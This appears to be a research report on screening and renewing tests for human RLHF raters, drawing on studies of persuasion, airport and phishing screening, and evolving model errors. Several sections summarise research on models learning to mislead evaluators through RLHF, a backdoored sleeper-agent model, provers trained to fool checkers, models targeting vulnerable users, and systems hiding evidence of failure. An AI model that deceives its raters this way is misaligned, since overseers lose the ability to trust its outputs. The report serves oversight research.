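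A developer therefore shouldn't replace planted items with a questionnaire about how well candidates understand AI or how much they trust it. Parrish and colleagues' survey supports this, since workers who said they ignored the arguments were no more accurate than those who used them. The experiment also shows that susceptibility can change within 15 minutes. If training can lower it that quickly, a test result may become inaccurate when raters learn something new, and the effect of the training may also fade.

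Other studies leave open whether individuals differ in lasting ways. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) compared language models with people who had a financial incentive to persuade, using both truthful and deceptive persuasion. It did not follow participants over time, and it leaves to future research whether thinking style, digital literacy or familiarity with AI affects who is persuaded. Developers would most like to use these characteristics when choosing raters.

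*Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) cites research by Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, which found that political advertisements written by AI were slightly more persuasive when they matched the reader's personality. If planted answers work in the same way, a rater who resists one style of argument may be more vulnerable to another. A test that used only one style would then overestimate some raters' resistance and underestimate that of others.

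### Applying a screen on one subject to another

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, the study of COVID-19 claims mentioned earlier, examined how raters' existing beliefs affect their judgement. The researchers surveyed 650 people in the United States and selected 68 as judges. Half held mainstream scientific views. The other half were sceptics, defined as people who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks were ineffective.

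Judges first said whether a claim was true and how confident they were. They then went through three rounds of consultancy or debate with GPT-4o, which could cite reliable and unreliable websites, and judged the claim again. Each format produced 448 usable sessions.

| Measure | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of a correct verdict, mainstream judges compared with sceptics | 0.70 times | 1.10 times |
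| Range of plausible values | 0.42 to 1.10 | 0.71 to 1.71 |
| Brier score before the discussion | 0.266 | 0.272 |
| Brier score after the discussion | 0.335 | 0.231 |

Mainstream judges appeared to do worse than sceptics when they heard from one adviser (consultancy), and about as well when they heard from two (debate). Debate raised accuracy over consultancy by 15.2% among mainstream judges and 4.7% among sceptics. But the range of plausible values for the difference between the groups includes zero in each format, as does the range for the difference in how much debate helped. These results are a reason to check for such differences, but don't prove they exist.

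Judges' Brier scores were worse after a consultancy than before it, and worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%. A screen based on consultancy and one based on debate could therefore give quite different impressions of the same pool of raters.

The study can't show whether people who judge COVID-19 claims well also judge climate claims well, because only AI models judged the climate claims. The comparison would also have needed a more balanced set of climate claims. With 146 true and 37 false, anyone who approved them all would have been right about 80% of the time.

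It does suggest how a screen on one subject could fail on another. A judge's score on COVID-19 claims may depend partly on whether the false claims fit the judge's existing beliefs. Someone who rejects a false claim about vaccines because it contradicts their views has not shown that they can find faults in arguments. They may accept an equally flawed argument on a subject where their views favour the wrong answer. A tester can measure the effect of prior beliefs by including false claims that each group of judges would like to believe and true ones that each group would like to reject.

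How the researchers chose the debate judges also complicates the comparison. They kept 51 of the 68 people from the consultancies, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Selection or practice may explain some of the improvement in the debates. A benefit from selection would be encouraging for screening, but the researchers changed the format at the same time, so the effects of selection and format can't be separated.

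The study also gives some evidence on whether a developer could save money by simulating raters. The researchers gave GPT-4o the background and beliefs of real judges and had it assess the claims those judges had seen. Its verdicts matched theirs about 65% of the time in consultancies and 66% in debates, compared with 50% by chance. In debates, the simulated judges were also more accurate than the human judges, at 78.5% against 70.1%. A developer that used such simulations to forecast its raters' mistakes would miss many and probably expect too few.

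### Lessons from airport screening and simulated phishing

Two older uses of planted items help show what long-term monitoring can reveal about individuals. One is Threat Image Projection, the airport system described earlier, which gives each screener a monthly score for spotting fictitious weapons.

How far a supervisor can trust one month's score depends on its reliability, the share of the variation between scores that reflects lasting differences between people. If screeners varied as much as the candidates in the Beta(4, 6) pool, the reliability of a score based on n planted images would be

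n / (n + 10)

The supervisor should also expect this correlation between two separate months, even if nobody's ability changed. With ten images a month, it would be only 0.5. A supervisor who saw such a correlation might think that ability was unstable, when the scores were based on too few images.

The chance of failing at least once through bad luck also grows when people have to pass every month. The table uses the example of a good screener who misses 20% of planted weapons, under a standard that allows 30%.

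| Planted images a month | Reliability of the monthly score | Chance that the good screener fails at least once in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 79% |
| 40 | 0.80 | 41% |
| 120 | 0.92 | About 4% |

These are calculations rather than results from airports, and they apply equally to raters. They suggest that a developer with only a few hidden items a month should combine several months of results before acting on a score.

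Airport screening is probably easier to monitor than rating, because there is little dispute about whether a bag contains a weapon, and the weapon doesn't come with an argument that it is harmless. A high score also shows only that a screener finds fictitious weapons. Real weapons that a screener misses usually go unrecorded, just as wrong answers that a rater approves usually enter the training data unnoticed. Reliable scores on planted items are therefore necessary for a good prediction, but they don't show that the prediction is right.

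Simulated phishing helps answer a different question, whether a failure depends more on the person or the item. Phishing emails trick people into clicking harmful links or giving away passwords. Many employers send their staff harmless imitations and record who clicks. Some of these emails, or lures, are much more tempting than others.

Suppose one lure is about a missed parcel and another is about a pay change. The invented figures below compare ordinary employees with a susceptible minority whose odds of clicking are twice as high.

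| Lure | Ordinary employees who click | Susceptible employees who click |
|---|---|---|
| Missed parcel | 5% | 10% |
| Change in pay | 30% | 46% |

An ordinary employee who gets the pay email is three times as likely to click as a susceptible one who gets the parcel email. If one employee in ten is susceptible, a click on the pay email raises the probability that the person who clicked is susceptible from 10% to only about 15%. Clicks on three equally tempting emails would raise it to about 29%, so most people who failed all three times would still be ordinary employees.

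The same problem arises when raters see different planted items. A developer that dismisses people after one failure will mainly dismiss those who happened to get the hardest item. In the lie-detection data, too, the message affected accuracy far more than the judge did, and Recchia and colleagues found that questions varied more than people. The developer should compare each rater's result with how often others approved the same item. It also needs to give each person many different items, because an item may be more likely to fool some people than others, just as someone waiting for a parcel is more likely to click on an email about one.

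The comparison with phishing is also limited. An employee usually sees the email while doing something else, and nobody has asked them whether it is genuine, so a click may reflect haste or curiosity more than a belief that it is. Raters know they are meant to judge each answer and have time set aside for it, so their results could depend more on lasting differences in skill.

### How a screen changes who does the rating

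A screen that predicts later judgement well can still change the make-up of the pool. If sceptics judge 65% of claims correctly in consultancies, the odds reported in the COVID-19 study imply that mainstream judges would get about 57% right. With a pass mark of seven out of ten, 51% of the sceptics would pass but only 30% of the mainstream judges. If equal numbers of each took the screen, sceptics would make up 63% of those who passed.

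With debates, 65% of sceptics would again pass, along with 57% of the mainstream judges, and the pool would end up 47% sceptical. The developer would have changed the balance of beliefs among its raters just by choosing one format over the other. The study couldn't establish that the groups differed, so the actual effect might be smaller or absent, but a developer would need to record pass rates by group to notice it.

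Language and education could have similar effects. Someone reading in a second language may need longer to find a fault that depends on the exact wording, so a strict time limit would partly test reading speed. If the paid work has the same limit, the result may still predict performance, but the developer might do better to allow more time in both the test and the work. Medical items favour people with medical training, which is reasonable for raters who will judge medical answers but less so for those who will judge travel advice.

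Whether a narrower pool matters depends on what the raters are judging. The correct answer about the 2020 rice harvest doesn't depend on who is asked. But many ratings also reflect tastes, such as how long, cautious or informal an answer should be. Suppose raters in one half of the original pool prefer the shorter of two answers 70% of the time, and those in the other half prefer it 40% of the time.

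| | Original pool | After a screen that leaves 63% from the first half |
|---|---|---|
| Raters' preference for the shorter answer | 55% | 59% |
| Model's use of the shorter answer after training | 73% | 86% |

The second row uses the earlier training formula with β = 5 and a starting model that gives each answer half the time. The screen had nothing to do with length and moved the raters' average preference by only four percentage points. Training turned that shift into a 13-point difference in the model's behaviour.

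A developer can avoid much of this by having raters who pass the screen decide which answers are correct, and a broader group choose between the correct ones. This means paying for two ratings on some outputs, and the method works less well where people disagree about which questions have a factual answer.

Another option is to keep one pool but give more weight to raters from groups whose share the screen reduced. In the example, each rater from the larger group would count as about 0.8 of a person and each from the smaller group as about 1.4. This restores the original 55% only if the people who passed have the same tastes as those in their group who failed. That could easily be wrong, since patience with long answers might help someone find faults in them. To check, the developer can ask candidates for a few ordinary preferences before the screen and, within each group, compare the answers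 of those who pass with those of people who fail.

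## Whether the test goes out of date as models improve

A rater who passes a screen has shown that they can reject wrong answers from the models that existed when the tester wrote the items. Developers replace their models every few months, and raters' verdicts help train the replacements. The same rater could therefore pass the test and still approve many wrong answers from the next model.

### Screened raters before and after RLHF

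The closest evidence comes from Wen and colleagues, who tested whether RLHF makes a model's wrong outputs more convincing by having people judge outputs from before and after RLHF.

In the question-answering task, a small version of Meta's Llama 2 chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Raters could read the passage and had three minutes for each question. In the programming task, a small DeepSeek model wrote Python programs, and raters had ten minutes to test each one. The team sampled 250 questions for each task. Raters didn't know which version of the model they were judging, and no rater saw the same question twice.

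The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, each with its own reward model. One reward model imitated verdicts that Khan and colleagues had collected from judges, and the other learned from votes in Chatbot Arena. There were too few ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the dataset. Raters checked programs in a similar way, writing an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot.

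| Training reward | False acceptance rate, before and after | Verdicts that were wrong, before and after | Raters whose error rate rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, judges' verdicts | 41.0%, then 65.1% | 42.9%, then 58.5% | 71% |
| Question answering, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7%, then 70.2% | 40.8%, then 48.2% | 76% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 29.6%, then 47.9% | 31.3%, then 45.7% | 90% |

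The false acceptance rates cover only questions that both versions got wrong, so the increase can't come from one version failing on harder questions.

Raters might simply have become more lenient, but the Chatbot Arena figures suggest otherwise. After training, raters approved 9.4 percentage points more answers. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that discusses the experiment, gives the change in actual correctness as a fall of 1.8 points. The rise in approvals minus the change in correctness is 11.2 points, which equals the growth in wrong approvals minus the growth in wrong rejections. The two kinds of mistake together grew by 7.4 points. Wrong approvals therefore grew by

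(11.2 + 7.4) / 2 = 9.3 points

Almost all of the extra approvals went to wrong answers, so raters had become worse at telling right from wrong.

Wen and colleagues read the outputs and the raters' comments to find out why. Before training, the question-answering model often contradicted itself or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, it argued more consistently and invented more believable quotations and statistics. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed raters' simple tests. In one case, its program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full test suite, compared with 58.3% for the version before training.

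Lack of effort doesn't explain the result. Raters used the full three minutes for both versions of the question-answering model, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds versus 540).

All of these raters had passed the ten-item screens described earlier, which removed people for very low accuracy, blind agreement, cheating or carelessness. Neither screen tested specifically for resistance to persuasion, and the question-answering raters who passed still approved more than 40% of the wrong answers the model gave before RLHF.

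The experiment can't show whether screening helped because it had no unscreened comparison group. It also provides little evidence about individual raters. If the researchers spread the question-answering work evenly, each of the 35 raters judged only about seven answers from each version, so those whose error rate didn't rise may just have been lucky.

The researchers also trained versions of both models on correctness instead of imitated approval. Correctness improved, and false acceptance rose far less. This suggests that the flawed reward, more than the extra training, made the wrong outputs convincing.

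### Flaws in the training set-up

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the study's code and argued that its training was unrealistic. Their main criticisms concern the question-answering task:

- The software cut the stories so short that the model usually had too little information to find the right answer. By GPT-4o's assessment, this was true of about 86–88% of the examples.
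- The reward models saw the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story. They could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it.

If a model can't find the right answer and its reward model can't recognise it, the model can only improve by sounding more convincing. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model by the end chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

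They then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with a newer Llama model, gave both the model and the reward model the full stories, and made some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it stayed near 50%. When they used the newer model but kept the original restrictions on the stories, accuracy stayed close to chance and did not fall as the reward rose. The original result therefore seems to depend on details of the set-up.

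In the programming experiment, they found that the software also cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length. The length limit may have encouraged dense code, which raters found hard to read. They did not rerun that experiment or the other question-answering version.

According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that the limits were part of the design, because real evaluation also involves shortened texts and incomplete information. The reply has some merit, since raters often can't read everything. But the original researchers did not mention these limits in their paper, and a developer would normally try to give a model enough information to answer.

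The critics didn't repeat the human study. Raters in the original experiment had the passages in front of them and still approved the wrong answers, so the critique gives little reason to doubt that these outputs misled these people. It gives more reason to doubt that ordinary RLHF would produce such outputs as often. Chandna and colleagues themselves accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has happened in deployed systems trained on user feedback.

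*Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides some further evidence by comparing models before and after RLHF. On a set of shopping conversations, the share of responses with the highest satisfaction rating rose to more than 80%, and four kinds of misleading language became more common. One was paltering, or using true statements to create a false impression, as the India answer does with exports. On a set of political questions, the increases ranged from about 4% to 10%. The study measured satisfaction and language, so it doesn't give a false acceptance rate.

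In Wen and colleagues' experiment, screened raters' false acceptance rates rose by 18 to 24 percentage points when the errors changed. It is safest for testers to treat this as a warning that the rise can be large, because the result can't be used to predict how much the rates would rise with a particular new model.

### Deliberate and unintended deception

Testers produce many planted items by telling a model to mislead. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the misleading arguments emerged from training without any such instruction. A method that detects deliberate deception may miss arguments that become misleading this way.

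Wen and colleagues tested this with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity instead of its text. An earlier team had used one on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to write flawed programs whenever a certain trigger appeared in the prompt. Given a flawed program and a sound one, that probe rated the flawed one as more suspicious 99.3% of the time. Wen and colleagues refined the method and applied it to their own programming model after RLHF, where it did little better than chance.

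Raters read text, not internal activity, so the result doesn't show that they would fail in the same way. But other studies found similar signs. CriticGPT, trained mostly on inserted bugs, had a smaller advantage over people on natural bugs, and Michael and colleagues' judges often weren't fooled when GPT-4 was told to lie. A screen made only of instructed deception could pass raters who recognise that style but accept a model's ordinary mistakes. A tester can check for this by adding errors that a model made after RLHF without being told to, and comparing how often the same raters approve each kind.

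### Errors that older models didn't make

A current model is unlikely to name India as the largest rice producer, so this item has become less representative of the errors that a rater will meet at work. It hasn't become wrong or easier, because it still tests whether the rater notices that exports don't measure a harvest.

*When Rubrics Fail* (2026) gives some evidence of how errors change as models improve. It used AI systems to look for mistakes in medical answers from several models. Answers from stronger models tended to contain fewer detectable errors, and the systems caught errors in longer answers less often. OpenAI's o3 wrote answers with a median length of 492 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 204 for a weaker medical model. Length accounted for roughly 35–43% of the difference in detection between models, and the rest is unexplained.

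These checks were automated, and human raters may respond differently to length. Still, if all the planted answers are three sentences long, a tester should be cautious about using the results to predict how raters will judge a page of text.

### Models that learn what screened raters miss

The screen may also affect which errors the next model makes. This is an inference from how RLHF works, and no published study appears to have tested it directly.

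Suppose a screen selects people who are good at spotting invented statistics but worse at noticing missing facts. The table shows the result of applying the earlier training formula to their verdicts, with the log-odds of approval as the reward and β set to 1.

| Type of answer | Screened raters approve | Share of answers before training | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 90% | 80% | 98.9% |
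| Wrong, with an invented statistic | 10% | 10% | 0.2% |
| Wrong, leaving out a crucial fact | 40% | 10% | 0.9% |

Training on these verdicts would cut wrong answers from 20% of the total to about 1%, but most of those left would be the kind raters miss. The false acceptance rate would therefore rise from 25% to 36%, even though the raters' skills hadn't changed. An old test with equal numbers of both kinds of error would still give a rate of 25%.

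The outlook is worse on questions that the model can't answer correctly. Training can then only replace one kind of wrong answer with another, so the number of wrong answers stays the same and the false acceptance rate rises to 36%. Something similar may have happened in Wen and colleagues' question-answering task, where the model couldn't work out most of the right answers from the shortened stories.

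*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) describes the problem mathematically for evaluators who see only part of what an AI system did. In one example, the evaluator sees a log of the system's commands but not all of their effects. Under some conditions, RLHF favours a system that hides evidence of failure, so the evaluator overestimates its performance.

The nearest experiment, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), trained a "sneaky" model to write wrong solutions to school maths problems that a smaller AI checker would accept. As training continued, the flaws became subtler and human judges' accuracy on these solutions fell, even though the training used only the AI checker's verdicts. Errors that get past one checker can therefore get past another. However, the training directly rewarded this model for deceiving the checker, whereas RLHF only rewards approval.

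A few weak raters could also have a disproportionate effect. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) describes models trained on feedback from simulated users, some of whom would give positive feedback to harmful advice. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, the model learned to recognise them from the conversation and behave badly only with them. A prompt usually doesn't show which paid rater will judge the answer, so a model has less opportunity to do this with raters. But if the weak raters judge most of the answers in one language or subject, the prompt could reveal where errors are likely to pass.

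### When experts struggle to supply the truth

A tester can update the test only as long as someone can correctly judge the new model's outputs. This can become very difficult in fields such as research mathematics.

*First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes a benchmark in which mathematicians contribute problems from their own research, along with unpublished proofs. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) used the results to test AI proof checkers. Two or three mathematicians had refereed each attempt by four AI systems. The researchers left out one system whose proofs each contained many errors. Of the remaining 16 proofs, 13 were flawed, with 24 errors in total. Each verdict thus needed several specialists, even though the contributors already had proofs of their own.

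Errors are harder to find when there is no known proof to compare against. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), the AI checking system OSVerify found a significant mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. Outside experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, but the main conclusions survived revision. Even after experts can no longer reliably find errors themselves, they may therefore still be able to confirm the ones pointed out to them.

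Automatic checking doesn't fully solve the problem. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. It published both a paper and code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check a proof. According to the German radio report *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* (Deutschlandfunk Nova, 2026), a team took two weeks of detailed checking to notice that the two versions didn't match, and OpenAI confirmed the mismatch. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, who led the team, believes the code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Even so, a rater who approved the paper because the code had passed would have relied on a check of a different argument.

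Two weeks of one expert's full-time work would cost about $8,800 at the earlier rate of $110 an hour, compared with $53 for a 29-minute audit. Few raters judge research mathematics, and experts can still settle questions about harvests and most contracts. When they can't settle a question, the tester can insert an error into work that experts have verified, or withhold a text from raters, as in sandwiching. Both methods keep the answer key reliable, but neither shows how raters handle the new model's own mistakes.

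### How persuasive AI arguments have become

If newer models argue better, even a familiar error could fool more people. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* describes a persuasion experiment in which 888 people answered ten two-choice questions for money. Some worked alone. The others chatted about each question with a persuader, either a paid human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. The persuader argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others.

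| Condition | Quiz takers' accuracy |
|---|---|
| No persuader | 70.2% |
| Claude argued for the right answer | 82.4% |
| Person argued for the right answer | 78.0% |
| Claude argued for the wrong answer | 55.1% |
| Person argued for the wrong answer | 62.4% |

The persuasion effect was 15.1 percentage points for Claude and 7.8 for people. In a follow-up with partly different questions, it was 17.5 points for DeepSeek v3.

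Claude's advantage shrank by about one point with each question, mainly because people became more resistant when it argued for wrong answers. After quiz takers had confidently seen through one of its false arguments, they followed its advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. Raters could become suspicious in the same way during a test, which is another reason to check the results against items hidden in their ordinary work.

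Quiz takers also differed widely in how often they followed Claude to a wrong answer. The standard deviation was 32 percentage points, whereas chance alone would give about 24 with roughly five such questions each. This suggests that some people were more easily misled than others, at least within one session, and a screen could try to detect that difference.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, against stronger human opponents. In most of the experiments, people discussed a British policy question and rated their agreement with a position before and after. On a 100-point scale, AI moved their ratings 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did. AI still led by 4.1 points after the debaters had studied its methods.

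The AI's lead disappeared when the researchers restricted it to messages as short and slow as a person's. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without those limits and about 12 with them. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also poor at noticing falsehoods, since the share of inaccurate claims barely correlated (0.05) with their sense that the other party had lied or made things up.

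Raters may do better than these people, who were giving opinions and weren't asked to check facts. Neither study tracked the same raters' false acceptance rates across model generations. But the findings suggest that a planted answer with one supporting claim is an easy test. If a new model typically supports its answers with ten claims, some planted answers should too.

Among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again, typically ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading does little to protect ratings, because raters judge an argument within minutes of reading it.

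### Why selection fails when all raters share an error

A screen improves a pool of raters by keeping those who do better than the rest. If all the raters make the same mistake, a stricter pass mark shrinks the pool without improving it.

Suppose some wrong answers contain invented statistics and others leave out a crucial fact. Raters vary on the invented statistics as in the earlier Beta(4, 6) pool, and they take the same ten-item test on answers of that kind. Every rater has an 80% chance of approving an answer that leaves out a crucial fact.

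| Wrong answers that leave out a crucial fact | False acceptance rate without a screen | False acceptance rate with a screen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 27% |
| Half | 60% | 54% |
| 90% | 76% | 75% |

The screen's benefit falls from 13 percentage points to about one, although it still selects exactly the same people.

As with majority votes, adding more raters doesn't remove the mistakes they share. In a post about debate between AI systems, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, warns that even a low rate of human error on ordinary questions may be misleading. People might be wrong on only 1% of them, but trained AI debaters could steer towards exactly those questions. As a partial remedy, the institute proposes letting one debater overrule a limited share of the human answers, so that the other can win only with an argument that survives some human mistakes. One reader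 objected that nobody can measure that share where there is no ground truth. Someone replied that larger and more expert teams could be used to get better answers where possible.

Some shared errors come from shortcuts that many people use. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that evaluators relied heavily on an answer's length, formality and number of citations. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested several kinds of flaw in written reasoning and found that omissions were the hardest for both people and AI models to detect. Readers can see a contradiction or an invented fact in the text, but they have to work out that something is missing. An AI assistant may therefore miss the same omissions as the rater it is helping.

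Choosing people from different backgrounds may not be enough. Hackenburg and colleagues divided participants by demographic, political and psychological characteristics and found that AI had a clear advantage over human persuaders in 45 of 49 groups. The advantage was only 1.6 points smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 against 7.0).

Dropping every item that fools nearly everyone can hide an error that most raters share. Once experts have confirmed the answer key, it is better to keep these items in a separate set and leave them out of individual scores. They show which errors the developer needs to address through training, better tools or expert review.

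### A procedure for renewing the test

To find out whether a test has aged, the tester needs to compare old and new errors while keeping the raters the same. Wen and colleagues provide a model for this in their comparison of two versions on questions that both got wrong. A tester could extend it as follows:

1. Set aside a fixed group of old wrong answers, with right answers to go with them. Limit who sees them, because leaked items would make raters look better than they are.
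2. When a new model arrives, collect wrong and right answers from it on similar subjects, and have experts confirm the verdicts. Use the same questions as in the old set where the new model still gets them wrong.
3. Choose both sets by the same rule. If the old items are there because they fooled a pilot group and the new ones are a random sample, the old ones will be harder for that reason alone.
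4. Before collecting any verdicts, write down how large a gap will retire the test.
5. Mix the two sets and give them to the same raters without labels. No rater should see a question twice.

Suppose the old and new sets each have 60 wrong answers and 60 right ones. Forty raters each judge half of the wrong answers and half of the right ones in each set, or 120 answers per rater. They approve 27% of the old wrong answers and 39% of the new ones, a gap of 12 percentage points.

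The margin of error depends mainly on the number of answers, because some errors are much more convincing than others. If the standard deviation of approval rates across wrong answers is 20 points, the margin here is about 8 points. With 20 wrong answers in each set, it would be at least 12 points no matter how many raters took part.

The developer should base the retirement gap on the harm it is willing to accept. If it can tolerate a false acceptance rate of at most 37%, and raters approve 27% of the old wrong answers, the retirement gap is 10 percentage points.

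| True gap between new and old errors | Chance that the measured gap reaches 10 points |
|---|---|
| 0 points | Under 1% |
| 5 points | 11% |
| 10 points | 50% |
| 15 points | 89% |
| 20 points | 99% |

A tester who measured a gap of 12 points would stop using the test. Setting the limit in advance matters because a tester who has just paid for a screen will be tempted to explain away a bad result.

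The old items show whether the errors or the raters have changed. Suppose the same raters approved 27% of the old wrong answers when they joined.

| Old wrong answers approved now | New wrong answers approved now | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 27% | 28% | The test has not noticeably aged |
| 27% | 39% | The new model's errors are harder for these raters to catch |
| 37% | 39% | The raters have become more careless or more trusting |
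| 15% | 39% | The raters have learned the old items or the errors in them |

The gap alone would be misleading in the last two cases. It would be only 2 points if raters had become worse at everything, and 24 points if they had improved on the old errors without getting worse on the new ones.

Approval rates for the right answers show whether the gap comes from lower sensitivity (d′) or only from raters being more willing to approve. If raters approve 85% of the old right answers and 86% of the new ones, d′ falls from about 1.6 to 1.4. If they approve 91% of the new right answers, d′ stays at about 1.6, and clearer instructions might be enough.

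If new items cost as much as those in the earlier budget, the 120 new answers would cost about $47,000 and the raters' time another $12,000. The cost could grow as models improve, because errors would be harder to find. To find 60 errors from a model that is wrong 2% of the time, experts would have to check about 3,000 randomly chosen answers, which would cost $159,000 at $53 each. An AI critic could narrow the search, but it would tend to find errors that AI can detect. A developer that can't afford the full test for every model could run the smaller 20-item version first. That version would probably detect a gap as large as those in Wen and colleagues' study but could easily miss a 10-point gap.

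A developer that retires the test may not need to replace its raters. It can first have a wider group, including some people who failed the original screen, judge the new wrong answers. If each person judges 30 and the average approval rate is 39%, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 9 points even if everyone were equally good at catching the errors. A standard deviation of about 17 points would suggest that some people are much better at it than others, so a new screen could find them. If it is close to 9, the raters probably share the weakness, and the developer would have to train them, give them better ways to check or send that kind of answer to experts.
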